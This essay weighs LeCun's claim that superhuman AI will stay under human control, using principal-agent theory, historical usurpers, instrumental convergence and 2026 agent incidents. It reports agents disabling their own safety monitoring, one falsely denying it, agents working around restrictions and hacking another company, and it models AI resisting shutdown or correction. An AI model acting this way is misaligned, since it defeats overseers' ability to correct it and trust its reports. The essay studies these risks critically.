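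The director also has to judge results. She can't tell a good incision from a bad one, but she can count deaths, compare her hospital with others and listen to patients. She could judge an AI system the same way wherever its results are visible. She would struggle if the results took decades to appear, or if the system compiled the figures. *Governing AI Agents* adds that ordinary monitoring may fail when systems act at great speed and scale or in ways that surprise people.

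### Delegating to someone who knows more

Economists call the person who delegates a task the *principal* and the one who carries it out the *agent*. The principal-agent problem arises when the two want different things and the principal can't see everything the agent knows or does. A homeowner who asks a roofer whether her roof needs replacing has this problem, because only the roofer knows the answer and he earns more if it is yes.

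She can't solve it with a perfect contract, because she doesn't know enough about roofs to cover every possibility. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares gaps in contracts to the difficulty of specifying an AI system's goals, and suggests that designers could learn from how law and economics deal with incomplete contracts. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) applies the same theory to language models, citing evidence that some of them pursue their own goals and deceive the people they work for.

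An agent can have hidden knowledge or different aims without being more intelligent than the principal. The roofer may be no cleverer than the homeowner. But greater intelligence can make hidden knowledge much harder to uncover, and a mathematical model is useful here.

### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) models a boss whose subordinate may know more than the boss does. It separates formal authority, which is the right to decide, from real authority, which is actual control over the decision. For example, a company's shareholders have formal authority over its directors but usually have little control over what the directors do.

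In the model, a principal and an agent have to choose among several projects that look alike until somebody investigates them. At least one would be a disaster, so neither wants to choose blindly. The principal investigates and learns which project is best for her with probability E. The agent investigates as well and learns which is best for him with probability e. What happens next depends on who has learned something:

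- If the principal is informed, she picks her favourite project, whatever the agent proposes.
- If only the agent is informed, he proposes his favourite and she accepts it. On average it is worth something to her, and she has nothing better to put in its place.
- If neither is informed, they do nothing.

The agent's choice therefore prevails with probability (1 − E)e. The principal always keeps the right to overrule him, but it is of little use when she doesn't know what to choose instead.

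Her payoff also depends on how well their interests match. Let B be the value to her of her favourite project, and let α be the fraction of B that she gets, on average, from the agent's favourite. Ignoring the cost of investigating, her expected payoff is EB + (1 − E)eαB. The table compares a manager who keeps up with her staff with one who has fallen far behind hers.

| | Agent's choice prevails | Principal's payoff if α = 0.9 | Principal's payoff if α = 0.2 |
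|---|---|---|---|
| Manager who keeps up (E = 0.9, e = 0.9) | 9% | 98% of B | 92% of B |
| Manager left behind (E = 0.1, e = 0.99) | 89% | 90% of B | 28% of B |

The manager who keeps up with her staff barely needs to care what they want. The manager who has fallen behind them has the same title and the same right to overrule, but her results depend almost entirely on her staff's aims. She does very well if their aims closely match hers, but otherwise she loses almost three-quarters of what she could have had, even though nobody has disobeyed her.

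LeCun's forecast about AI staff is consistent with this model. Entrepreneur reports that he expects designers to build superintelligence slowly and steadily so that its only aim is to carry out the tasks people give it. That would make α equal to 1, and the manager left behind would get 99% of B. But the model shows that if AI knows far more than its managers, the managers' safety comes from matched aims (the subject of premise 4) and hardly at all from their position.

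Even with α at 0.2, the manager left behind is right to keep her staff, because without them she would get only 10% of B. So people could have good reasons to keep delegating to AI systems whose aims match theirs rather poorly. The reasoning fails if α is negative, meaning that the agent's favourite project harms her on average. She should then reject every proposal she can't check, but only if she knows α is negative. Aghion and Tirole assume that it is positive and that she knows its value.

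The principal also chooses how hard to investigate. An informed principal gets B, while an uninformed one can expect eαB, so becoming informed is worth (1 − αe)B to her. This falls as the agent becomes more capable and as she trusts him more. With a simple cost curve, her best choice is to set E, her chance of being informed, to 1 − αe. If α is 0.9 and the agent's e rises from 0.5 to 0.99, E falls from 55% to 11%. If she knew that α was really 0.2, she would raise E to 80%. She does worst if she believes that α is 0.9 when it is 0.2, because she then checks little and ends up with less than 30% of B. A system that behaved well on every task people could check, and differently on the rest, might put its users in this position.

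In the model, a subordinate helps his boss investigate only if he gains from her being well informed. He gains if the share of his best payoff that he would get from her favourite project is greater than e, his own chance of being informed and getting his way. If e is 0.99, he will help only if her choice would give him more than 99% of what his own would. So the more capable the subordinate, the more closely her interests must match his before he willingly makes her better informed. Aghion and Tirole also find that subordinates gain real authority when the boss has too many of them to supervise or too little time to decide. Both would be true of someone with a large staff of very fast AI assistants.

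However, E and e measure information, not intelligence. A dull clerk who has read the file can have more real authority than a brilliant minister who hasn't, but the minister can correct this by reading it. Clever human staff rarely control their managers partly because the gap between them is usually small enough to close with a few days' work. A manager might not be able to close the gap with a superhuman AI system however long she worked. LeCun can fairly answer that checking an answer is often easier than finding it. This helps managers wherever they can recognise a good answer, but for many important decisions, such as whether to go to war, they can't.

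### Weber on officials

The German sociologist Max Weber described the same imbalance in government in the early twentieth century. He wrote in *Bureaucracy* that a political master, whether a monarch, a parliament or the whole people, is always a "dilettante facing the expert" when dealing with trained officials. His example is Frederick the Great, who ruled Prussia in the eighteenth century and issued angry decrees to abolish serfdom. The officials ignored the decrees as the passing ideas of an amateur, although Frederick commanded one of Europe's best armies and could have dismissed any of these men.

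Officials also protect their advantage. Weber thought that they prefer a badly informed parliament and keep their knowledge and intentions secret well beyond what their work requires. He concluded from this that an absolute monarch may have less influence over the administration than a constitutional one, because the absolute monarch depends on his officials for all his information, while the constitutional monarch also hears public criticism of them. People who could learn about an AI system's work only from that system would be in the absolute monarch's position.

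But Weber didn't think being needed was enough to give anyone power. If it were, he argued, slaves would have been powerful wherever the economy ran on their labour. He also listed ways rulers keep control. They put experts on councils where the members check one another, and they replace awkward officials from the queue of people hoping for promotion. Officials without property obey more readily because they can't afford to lose their posts.

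The example of slavery supports LeCun, since it shows that people can do nearly all of a society's work and still have no say in how it is run. But owners held slaves down mostly through their control of organised violence. The comparison is reassuring about AI only as long as people keep control of force and can use it without AI's help.

### Servants who displaced their rulers

Frederick's officials got their way on serfdom, but they never tried to take his throne. Some servants have gone further.

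By the early eighth century, the Merovingian kings of the Franks, in what is now France and western Germany, had little more than their title. The chief officer of their court, the mayor of the palace, ran the kingdom. In *The Life of Charlemagne*, Einhard describes a king who travelled by ox cart, lived on an allowance from the mayor, and gave ambassadors answers that others had suggested or imposed. In 751 the mayor, Pepin, took the crown and sent the last Merovingian to a monastery. Einhard served Pepin's son Charlemagne, so he had reason to make the old dynasty look ridiculous. Brittain, who writes on medieval kings, notes that papal accounts from the 750s do not support Einhard's claim that the pope approved.

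The royal title still gave the Merovingians some protection about a century after they had lost real authority, though it did not save the dynasty in the end. In the seventh century, according to *The Cambridge Medieval History Book IX*, an earlier strongman put his own son on the throne, and both died as a result. Pepin's father, Charles Martel, governed without a king in his last years, but a year of unrest after his death persuaded his sons to find another Merovingian and let him reign in name.

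The rulers of Egypt bought boys, mostly Turks from the steppe north of the Black Sea, trained them as cavalry and then freed them to serve as soldiers. The rulers thought these soldiers, the Mamluks, were safer servants because they had no local family or estates and owed everything to the sultan who had bought them. Their loyalty did not pass to his heir. In 1250 a new sultan, Turanshah, began to favour his own followers over his late father's Mamluks, and they killed him. Mamluks then ruled Egypt until the Ottomans conquered it in 1517.

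Stalin rose through a party post, without using an army or an inherited office. In 1922 the Russian Communist Party made him general secretary, which its better-known leaders regarded as an administrative job. It gave him influence over which local officials were promoted, and those officials helped to choose the delegates who elected the leadership. Within a year Lenin, who was seriously ill, had dictated a note urging his colleagues to remove Stalin from the post. They heard it after Lenin's death in 1924 but kept Stalin in the job. By 1929 he had defeated all his rivals and expelled Leon Trotsky, the most brilliant of them, from the country.

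Exceptional intelligence doesn't explain any of these takeovers well. The Mamluks won by force. Pepin had an army too, but he also held an office that his father and grandfather had held. Stalin used his position to build a following. He clearly had great political skill, and intelligence as defined here includes planning and judging people, so ability surely helped him. But Trotsky had plenty of ability and lost. In all three cases, those in power had come to depend on a servant for something they couldn't easily take back, whether soldiers, an administration or the power to make appointments. With AI, then, it matters a great deal what people hand over, and they will probably do so mainly because the system is intelligent.

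Historians remember these cases because they are unusual. Hundreds of millions of people work under someone less able, and almost none of them attempts anything like a coup. Many like their work, share their employer's aims or would hate the manager's job. An army may be the best example for LeCun's argument, because it shows that people with overwhelming force can obey for centuries. British soldiers could easily defeat the cabinet, yet no British government has fallen to its own army since the seventeenth century. Their obedience depends on shared norms and on each officer's uncertainty about whether others would join a revolt. These reasons might not hold for AI.

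Rulers also choose their servants, and this makes the peaceful record look more reassuring than it is. Pantoja, Gehlbach and Luo (2025), in *Relational Contracts and the Theory of Autocracy*, point out that economists have taken for granted who is the principal and who is the agent, which nobody can do in a dictatorship. In their model the agent can try to seize the principal's place. Gehlbach, in *Dictators and Their Viziers, Absent and Present*, describes three outcomes:

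- A bungling ruler has no deputy he can safely appoint, because the rewards needed to prevent a coup would cost more than the deputy is worth. Idi Amin of Uganda had no regular right-hand man.
- Most rulers choose someone neither too incompetent nor too competent, as Stalin did with Vyacheslav Molotov.
- A highly competent ruler can afford a highly competent deputy. Kemal Atatürk relied on İsmet İnönü for most of his fifteen years in power in Turkey. Gehlbach considers such partnerships exceptional.

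If this is right, some able staff obey less able rulers partly because the rulers have turned away anyone they could not control. Developers of superhuman AI, by contrast, want the most capable systems they can get. In the model, very able deputies are least dangerous to rulers who are very able themselves, and humans would not be in that position with superhuman AI.

Three illustrations do not test a theory, and there are other explanations for dictators' choices. *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* argues that dictators fear competent armies more because such armies often survive a change of regime, and so have little reason to defend the old ruler, than because they might stage a coup. Dictators also lack the courts and elections that make it safe for an ordinary manager to hire someone smarter than herself. LeCun's liking for colleagues smarter than himself is sensible in a company,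 partly because courts enforce its contracts.

### Does research on delegation apply to AI?

The economist Robin Hanson thinks this research should make people less afraid of AI. His *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* replied to the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who had described a future in which machines pursue targets that are easy to measure, such as profit or fewer complaints to the police. In that future, people gradually lose control over what they really care about. Hanson read this as a forecast that agents would take so much for themselves that their principals would end up far worse off than before.

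Hanson objected that the very large body of research on agency does not show that smarter agents are worse, other things being equal. It finds that delegation becomes harder when agents can hide information and actions, when results are difficult to measure, and when agents can easily coordinate. In most models, agents reason perfectly, which makes them in effect infinitely smart, yet the predicted losses are modest. Hanson suspected that a twelve-year-old monarch, for example, would do better with more capable people managing the kingdom.

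Edward V was exactly that age, twelve, when he became king of England in 1483, with his uncle Richard, an experienced soldier and administrator, as his protector. Within three months Richard had taken the crown, and the boy was never seen again after that summer. But when Louis XIV became king of France at four, Cardinal Mazarin, one of the ablest politicians in Europe, governed for him and strengthened the monarchy. Mazarin was an Italian-born churchman with no claim to the throne, so he needed the young king, while Richard was close enough to the succession to replace his nephew. Neither outcome depended on how intelligent the minister was, which supports Hanson's argument. But together they also show that a capable agent can help or ruin a ruler, depending on circumstances that "other things being equal" leaves out.

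Carlier and Davidson looked for models that resemble the case of AI and found very few. They consulted several specialists but found only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent. In standard models, the principal and the agent are usually both perfectly rational, so there is no gap in intelligence between them. Most standard models also assume that the principal knows every action open to the agent and that courts will enforce any contract. Changing such assumptions can sharply change the conclusions.

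They use LeCun as an example, quoting his view that harmful actions are "easily avoidable by simple terms in the objective". If he built a superintelligent system on that principle, they argue, he could not use an agency model to check whether he had thought of every harmful action, because the modeller chooses the list of possible actions at the start. They think new models might help estimate how much wealth and influence AI systems could gain from the tasks people delegate to them. What the systems would then do with those gains is a separate question. If an employee spends his wages on a gun and shoots his employer, he does her terrible harm, but an economist studying his contract would not count it as a cost of delegation.

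In the comments on their article, Hanson called this a standard complaint that anyone could make against any theory, since every theory rests on assumptions. He added that real employers often don't know what their staff could do, and that anyone who thinks AI is radically different should show why. That demand is reasonable for ordinary business. Companies already delegate to software that outperforms people at particular tasks, and the losses so far look more like those in his models than like Christiano's forecast.

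The researcher Stuart Armstrong gave one answer to that demand in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if...*. He argued that agents betray their principals as far as they can get away with it, so the losses in the research are modest because institutions and rivals catch and punish them. Carlier and Davidson think that contracts would remain enforceable while AI is about as intelligent as people, or if other powerful AI systems enforced them. They also expect people to stop using systems that they can't hold to an agreement. That safeguard works only if people notice the problem in time and can still manage without the systems.

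Armstrong overstates how readily people betray one another, since many stay honest when nobody is looking. But he is right about what Hanson's evidence depends on. Superhuman AI could change several items on Hanson's list, because it could hide more from its principals and its copies could coordinate more easily. The research doesn't show whether such agents would be safe or dangerous, because almost nobody has modelled a principal far less capable than the agent, which is the case LeCun's argument is about.

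Some evidence suggests that AI agents can have the classic principal-agent problem even though they don't work for a salary. A comment under Hanson's post summarises a 2023 experiment by Phelps and Ranson, who gave two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, a simple online shopping task. Both overrode the aims of the person they were shopping for, and GPT-4 held more rigidly to the values from its earlier training. Those models are now very old, but the experiment suggests a complication in LeCun's picture of a personal staff, which is that the company that trained the system is also a principal, and its wishes can conflict with the user's.

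### Losing control without a revolt

Pepin and the Mamluks each at some point had to act against their rulers. Kulveit and colleagues describe how people could lose control of their societies without any AI system seeking power or having to act against them in this way.

Kulveit and colleagues begin with why governments and economies serve people at all. One reason is that people vote, strike and choose what to buy. A less visible reason is that institutions need people. A government needs its citizens to pay taxes, staff its offices and fight its wars, so it has a reason to educate them and keep them reasonably content. Even a totalitarian government needs police officers and soldiers, who can refuse an order. Kulveit and colleagues think this second kind of influence may be the more important, though it is easy to overlook because no society has yet been without it. If AI did the work and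 guarded the streets, and taxes on its profits funded the state, institutions would need people less, and people would lose much of their influence.

Elections could continue and parliaments could still pass laws, but politicians might ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to draft them and what the existing law means. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, people would keep formal authority but lose real authority. The manager in the table who has been left behind is already in this position, although her staff have never disobeyed her.

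Nobody would have to plan this. A firm that checks every decision by its AI systems will be slower than a competitor that doesn't, and a country that keeps people in charge of its defences may fear one that has automated them. Each step can be sensible for whoever takes it. Efforts to resist in one area may also weaken people in another. For example, if a government supported its citizens out of AI profits, they would be better off, but they would rely on a government that no longer depended on them.

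This is a harder challenge to LeCun than a story about rebellious machines, because it could succeed even if premise 4 were true and every AI system had no drive to dominate and did exactly what its user asked. So Kulveit and colleagues argue that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions would not be enough.

That conclusion may be too strong. Staff who shared the public's aims and had a superhuman AI's knowledge could warn people that they were losing control and help them keep it. The danger is greatest if the systems serve a person or group with narrower interests. An AI system can match its company's aims almost perfectly and the public's only poorly, so α depends on which principal is meant. Even if everyone had a superintelligent staff, as LeCun promises, it would still be unclear how the interests of all those bosses would be reconciled.

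*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) raises a different doubt, noting that theories of gradual disempowerment generally assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled while people still did essential work, they would keep the influence that work gives them. This objection doesn't help LeCun much, because he himself assumes that AI will eventually surpass people in every domain.

Kulveit and colleagues' closest evidence comes from countries that depend on oil revenue. Their governments need less from taxpayers and can use the oil money to keep the loyalty of the army and the elite, which makes them more independent of their citizens. But Norway was a settled democracy when it found large amounts of oil in 1969 and has remained one, which suggests that strong institutions can survive after a state becomes less dependent on its citizens' taxes. Norwegians still staff the ministries,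 the courts and the army, though, so Norway doesn't show what would happen in a state that no longer needed its people for any of these.

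## Seeking power without a wish to dominate

Pepin and the Mamluks overthrew the rulers they served. LeCun's fourth premise is that AI systems will never try to do the same, because people will build them without a drive to dominate.

### Dominance as an evolved drive

In *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American in 2019, LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador argued that intelligence gives an animal the means to reach a goal but does not supply the goal. It does not create a drive to dominate, any more than horns do. Animals try to survive because natural selection built that instinct into even the simplest nervous systems. AI systems have not been through natural selection, they reasoned, so their intelligence can serve whatever goals people choose.

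The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker (2015) had made a similar argument in *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*. He wrote that stories about AI taking over "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence." In his view, despots are a product of natural selection, which shaped brain circuits that respond to testosterone in one species of primate. He found it telling that few technological prophets imagine AI developing "along female lines", able to solve problems without wanting to dominate anyone.

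Existing software suggests that ability alone does not produce ambition. Navigation programs plan routes better than most taxi drivers, yet they show no trace of it.

In their 2019 article, LeCun and Zador explain why people confuse intelligence with dominance by saying that intelligence "was key to social dominance" among our primate ancestors. This is awkward for LeCun because, if it is true, intelligence does help those who want power, and people's safety depends on machines not wanting it.

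AI also has an evolutionary past of a kind. Language models learn from human writing, which contains plenty of ambition, and they may reproduce some of it. *The Selfish Machine* quotes LeCun and Zador on natural selection and questions their assumption. Developers copy the systems that do well and drop the rest, which is a kind of selection. It mostly favours helpful and obedient systems, as farmers favoured placid cattle, but it also favours any system that behaves obediently only when people are watching. Even deliberate breeding has limits. Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* points out that dogs still occasionally bite and docile cattle still kick when distressed. LeCun could answer that breeders had to suppress an existing instinct, while AI developers can leave it out.

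### What orangutans do

LeCun argues that intelligence and the drive to dominate are separate, mainly by contrasting chimpanzees, baboons and wolves with orangutans, which he considers clever but not social.

Baboons are his best example. They are much less intelligent than orangutans, yet rank affects who eats first and who mates, and a daughter usually takes a rank just below her mother's. Wolves are a weaker example, because the popular picture of them fighting to become the "alpha" came largely from unrelated animals that people had penned together. The biologist David Mech pointed out in 1999 that a typical pack in the wild is a family led by the parents.

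Orangutans fit LeCun's description least well. Some adult males have large cheek pads, called flanges, and weigh up to twice as much as the others. *Flanged males have higher reproductive success in a completely wild orangutan population* (Scott, Banes and colleagues, 2024) reports that flanged males either avoid one another or fight. The researchers recorded what happened on Borneo when a second male approached a male with a female. The newcomer displaced an unflanged male in 60% of these encounters and a flanged male in only 10%, and no unflanged male ever displaced a flanged one. The team saw only six interactions between flanged males in 3,434 hours, which was too few to work out a ranking, although all six were consistent with a stable one.

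On Sumatra, a single flanged male is often dominant in his area. *Variation in developmental arrest among male orangutans* explains why his rivals have trouble finding mates. The dominant male also hears the long calls they make to attract females, and he is likely to chase the callers away. Orangutans are also somewhat social. In *The effects of sociability on exploratory tendency and innovation repertoires*, mothers with young spend about 15% of their time with other orangutans on Borneo and 25–45% on Sumatra.

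Male violence may also serve purposes other than rank. On Borneo, a four-month-old orangutan disappeared and its mother lost part of a foot. Knott, Scott and colleagues (2019) concluded in *Possible Male Infanticide in Wild Orangutans and a Re-evaluation of Infanticide Risk* that a male had probably killed the infant. Losing an infant lets a mother conceive again sooner, which can benefit a male who was not its father. Nobody saw the attack, and no other infant is known to have died at the site in 30 years of research.

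Some evidence does favour LeCun. *Conflict resolution in socially housed Sumatran orangutans (Pongo abelii)* found a low rate of aggression among captive orangutans. LeCun's article with Zador was also more careful than his later posts. LeCun and Zador acknowledged that male orangutans sometimes fight over females and that male elephants often fight for dominance, while female Asian elephants live in cooperative groups with no clear hierarchy. They concluded that dominance-seeking is more closely linked to testosterone than to intelligence.

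That comparison between the sexes supports premise 4 better than the comparison between species. Male and female orangutans are presumably about equally intelligent but behave very differently, so the drive to dominate can vary while intelligence stays the same. But the orangutans count against LeCun's view that the drive comes from living in groups, because the males live mostly alone and still compete for dominance when it can gain them something scarce.

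### The robot that fetches coffee

Stuart Russell accepts that machines have no evolved instincts, but he thinks they could be dangerous without them. He argues in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* that a machine will try to preserve itself whatever goal people give it, because the goal would be hard to achieve once the machine was switched off. Self-preservation would then be an *instrumental goal*, one pursued because it helps achieve another goal, as people usually pursue money.

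Russell put this to LeCun in 2019, after LeCun posted the article he wrote with Zador on Facebook. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the discussion. A commenter, Elliot Olds, began it by saying that an AI system told to make as much money as possible on the stock market would resist shutdown, since shutdown would end its earnings. Russell added a simpler case, in which a robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee, a human might switch it off on the way, and the robot has a button that disables the human. He said that pressing the button is necessarily part of the best plan for getting the coffee.

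Suppose the coffee is worth 1 to the robot and everything else is worth 0, and let p be the chance that the human switches it off. The robot can expect 1 − p if it leaves the human alone and 1 if it presses the button first, so pressing is better whenever p is above zero, even if p is only one in a million. This is true even if the robot doesn't hate anyone or care about its own survival.

LeCun replied that people would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a superintelligent machine open-ended goals without safeguards. The simplest safeguard is a penalty, k, for pressing the button. The expected value of pressing is then 1 − k, so the robot will press only if p is greater than k. If the penalty is 1 or more, it will never press. LeCun is right that a simple extra term solves the problem as Russell stated it.

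However, the penalty covers only the button. The robot could instead lock the kitchen door or wait until nobody was near the switch, gaining almost as much without incurring the penalty. Richard Mallah, another participant, said there are too many such caveats to write each one into an objective, and that companies have strong financial reasons to release AI before it is safe enough.

Zador questioned whether disabling people would be the best plan, since they might retaliate. He was right to raise this, because Russell's robot runs no risk when it presses the button. Suppose pressing it carries a chance r that other people stop the robot. Pressing then helps the robot only if r is smaller than p, so a clumsy robot would do better to leave the human alone. But r falls as a machine gets better at avoiding retaliation, so the threat of retaliation would protect people least against superhuman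 AI. Zador added that an all-powerful robot would have gentler options, such as a force field around its off switch. Russell answered that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the things he wants to prevent.

LeCun also replied that once the robot has delivered the coffee, it no longer has a reason to preserve itself. This is true of a single errand, but not of a standing instruction such as keeping an office supplied with coffee. He added that even a superintelligent machine would be vulnerable to physical attack, just as a virus can kill a far more intelligent person. He also proposed building a second machine solely to stop the first. Given similar computing power, he said, the second would win every time, "because specialized machines always beat general ones". That rule seems less reliable now than it did in 2019, since general-purpose language models have replaced specialised programs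 for many kinds of work. Bengio noted that when one AI system learns to judge another, its judgements tend to be biased.

LeCun then argued that instrumental goals influence behaviour much less than hardwired ones. Otherwise, he asked, why do orangutans not try to dominate each other? Many males do, but the inference is also flawed. Scott and colleagues found that even a flanged male could not keep other males away from females, who are scattered over a large area of forest. An orangutan would therefore gain little from trying to rule his neighbours, even if he calculated perfectly. If he doesn't try, that is very little evidence of how strongly an instrumental goal would influence a machine that had much to gain.

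### Correcting mistakes

Francesca Rossi, an AI researcher, then asked why people would build machines that did not share their values. Russell said that they do it all the time. He gave the example of social media companies, which had set their systems to maximise clicks, with harmful results. LeCun answered that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier. Russell thought this proved his point, because Facebook had put the wrong goal into a very powerful system and then had to replace it.

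LeCun considered the episode unremarkable. Nobody can predict every consequence of a set of incentives, he said, so people must be able to change the incentives when problems appear, as they do with laws. He expected this to be much easier with machines than with people, because engineers can alter a machine's goals directly. He thought he and Russell might disagree only about the risk of somebody accidentally building a machine both powerful enough to threaten humanity and impossible to correct.

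Bengio suggested that LeCun and Zador would be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem, while Russell would not accept the remaining risk. That risk grows with the number of systems. If 1,000 systems were each capable of catastrophe and each had an independent 99.9% chance of being safe, the chance that all of them were safe would be about 37%. LeCun would presumably say that developers will learn from small failures before any system is that dangerous. Bengio was less confident. He said that as systems become more powerful, they can more easily exploit gaps in their goals, and each mistake does more damage and leaves less time to react.

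### Why different goals can require the same means

The coffee robot is one example of a general claim called *instrumental convergence*. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems with very different goals would tend to protect themselves, acquire resources and prevent changes to their goals, unless their designers took steps against it. Nick Bostrom made the claim more precise in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He wrote that some things would make success more likely for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents would probably pursue them. This is a tendency with exceptions, such as a machine whose only goal was to be switched off.

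The prediction that machines will protect their goals poses the biggest problem for LeCun's answer about correcting mistakes. A robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee will fetch less of it if engineers give it a different goal, so it has a reason to stop them. The same is true of almost any other goal. LeCun compared correction to passing a law, but people can obey a new law without changing what they want.

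A simple example shows why staying switched on is useful for so many goals. Suppose a machine could end up in any of ten final situations. Shutdown leads to one of them, and staying on keeps the other nine available. If each is equally likely to serve the machine's goal best, staying on is the right choice for nine goals out of ten.

*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), by Alex Turner and four co-authors, proves a more general result. It measures the power of a position by how well a perfect planner could do from there, averaged over many possible goals. This is close to the ordinary meaning of having options. The result applies when one choice leaves open a copy of every option another choice offers, and more. Then, across all the ways of rearranging which situations any given goal values, at least as many of the rearranged goals favour the choice with more options as favour the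 other.

The theorem assumes a planner that always finds the best plan and knows exactly how its surroundings work. The results about avoiding shutdown apply when the planner cares about the distant future almost as much as the present. The model has no rival planners, so gaining power means keeping options open, and taking power away from people would be a further step. The theorem also covers goals that place a value on situations, and it doesn't show that most dispositions about conduct, such as a disposition to follow instructions, lead to power-seeking.

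Most important for LeCun, the theorem counts possible goals, and developers don't choose goals at random. If they reliably chose from the minority of goals that give no reason to resist shutdown, the size of that minority would not matter. In *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence*, Turner, writing as TurnTrout, complained that nobody in 2019 had seen what they should have been debating. They should have asked how probable it is, given their beliefs about a machine's likely goals, that seeking power is its best plan, or that it learns to seek power in training. These are separate questions because training may not produce a perfect planner.

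Dmitri Gallow argues in *Instrumental Divergence* that instrumental convergence supports much weaker conclusions than Bostrom's. He used decision theory to study an agent with randomly selected desires. He found that such an agent is biased towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve its desires and give it more choices later, but he found no general bias towards the other items on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources. He concluded that the biases he did find give at best weak support to the view that superintelligence would probably be catastrophic.

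Gallow's result limits Russell's argument without refuting it. If a bias is slight and affects only close decisions, good design could easily outweigh it. But two of the biases he confirmed are the ones that matter most for human control. An agent that prefers having more choices later has some reason to avoid shutdown, and one that preserves its desires has some reason to resist correction.

David Thorstad objects in *What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show* (2024) that these theorems are far from showing that a disaster would follow. A system might not pursue power even if power would be useful for its goal, and a system that did pursue some power might stop far short of disempowering humanity. For example, almost any charity could do more good with more money, but charities don't rob banks, because robbery is risky and the people who run charities think it is wrong.

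The risk involved in robbery would deter a machine only while people could catch and stop it, so it would deter superhuman AI less. Moral objections would work at any level of ability, provided that developers had managed to instil them. Thorstad is right that proving power useful does not prove that machines will seize it. But whether superhuman AI would seize it still depends a lot on the dispositions that developers build in, and LeCun's argument also depends on those dispositions.

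### Building in obedience

By 2023 LeCun was promising machines with hardwired drives to submit and guardrails against harmful acts. A machine that really valued obedience would have no reason to resist a new instruction, but the difficulty is specifying what it should value.

Suppose the coffee robot's designers make shutdown worth s to it, while coffee is still worth 1. The robot's expected value is then (1 − p) + ps, where p is again the chance of shutdown. If s is less than 1, the robot does better by preventing shutdown. If s is more than 1, it does better by provoking shutdown, perhaps by frightening people into switching it off. If s is exactly 1, it is indifferent, so it won't resist shutdown, but it won't take any trouble to keep the switch working either. Nate Soares and colleagues discussed such problems in *Corrigibility* (2015) but found no fully satisfactory solution.

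Russell proposes making the machine uncertain about what people want. *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), which he wrote with Dylan Hadfield-Menell and two others, shows how this could work. Suppose a machine estimates that its plan has a 70% chance of doing its owner 10 units of good and a 30% chance of doing 20 units of harm. If it goes ahead without asking, the expected benefit is 7 − 6 = 1. If it lets an owner who knows her own interests decide, she will stop the harmful plan, and the expected benefit rises to 7. The machine has a reason to keep its off switch working because the owner has information it lacks.

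This reason to defer weakens as the machine becomes more confident. If the owner decides wrongly with probability q, letting her decide is worth 7 − 13q, so the machine should defer as long as she is wrong less than about 46% of the time. But if the machine is 99% sure that the plan is good, it should defer only if she is wrong less than about 2% of the time. A superhuman AI system might often be that sure, and it might often be right. Designers who want it to obey anyway would have to make it value human control for some reason other than the quality of human decisions.

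In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, Pinker argues that the worry is self-refuting because it absurdly assumes an AI system brilliant enough to rewire human brains but too stupid to understand what its makers meant. He says the ability to balance conflicting goals is part of intelligence, not an extra that engineers might forget to install. The progress of language models supports his point about understanding, since a current model asked to fetch coffee would know that the request did not include hurting anyone.

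But by Pinker's own principle that "Being smart is not the same as wanting something", a machine could understand its makers' wishes perfectly and give them no weight. Russell similarly says that a machine may be well aware of the problems it causes people, but that they will not count as problems for it unless its goals include them. Separating intelligence from goals therefore weakens both the case for the alpha-male robot and Pinker's assurance that a clever machine will do what people meant.

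### The agents of 2026

In the 2019 debate LeCun also said that essentially no AI system was autonomous. He argued that systems learned in advance and then carried out a task without reference to the objective behind it, so they could not deviate spontaneously. By 2026 developers were running *agents*, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, and some have deviated.

OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents by 16 October, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Days later it described two more, according to ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). Agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one of them then falsely denied it. OpenAI said this might be harmless over-persistence, but it had no satisfying explanation. Anthropic's *Investigating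 unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude took unintended actions on real websites, in most cases by working around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the effects minimal but suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations.

LeCun had already said, in his interview with Fortune on 1 October, that he had "zero concerns" about the earlier incidents, including one in July in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," he said (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*). He blamed the sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain the agents, and called them leaky and horribly designed.

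This helps LeCun against anyone who expects AI to rebel out of ambition. If he is right, the agents wanted no rank or authority and were only trying to finish their assigned task, yet they still broke into another company's systems. Russell had predicted just that with his coffee robot, which is dangerous because it does exactly what people asked.

It is also doubtful that the agents did "exactly" what people had asked. If a lawyer asks a clerk for a file and the clerk breaks into a locked archive to get it, the clerk has done more than the lawyer asked, because the lawyer assumed the clerk would respect the lock. If the agents' instructions included the restrictions, the agents disobeyed them. If not, the developers left out something important, a mistake that LeCun said in 2019 only very stupid or incompetent people would make.

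LeCun's best reply is that these developers did not use his design. He wants guardrails inside the machine's objectives, while a sandbox confines a machine that may have no such guardrails, so the incidents do not show that his approach would fail. But premise 4 is also a prediction about what people will build, and he now says that many AI laboratories lack a basic grasp of cybersecurity. Two leading developers have released or tested agents without adequate safeguards. That makes it harder to rely on his assumption that competent engineers will take care of the problem.

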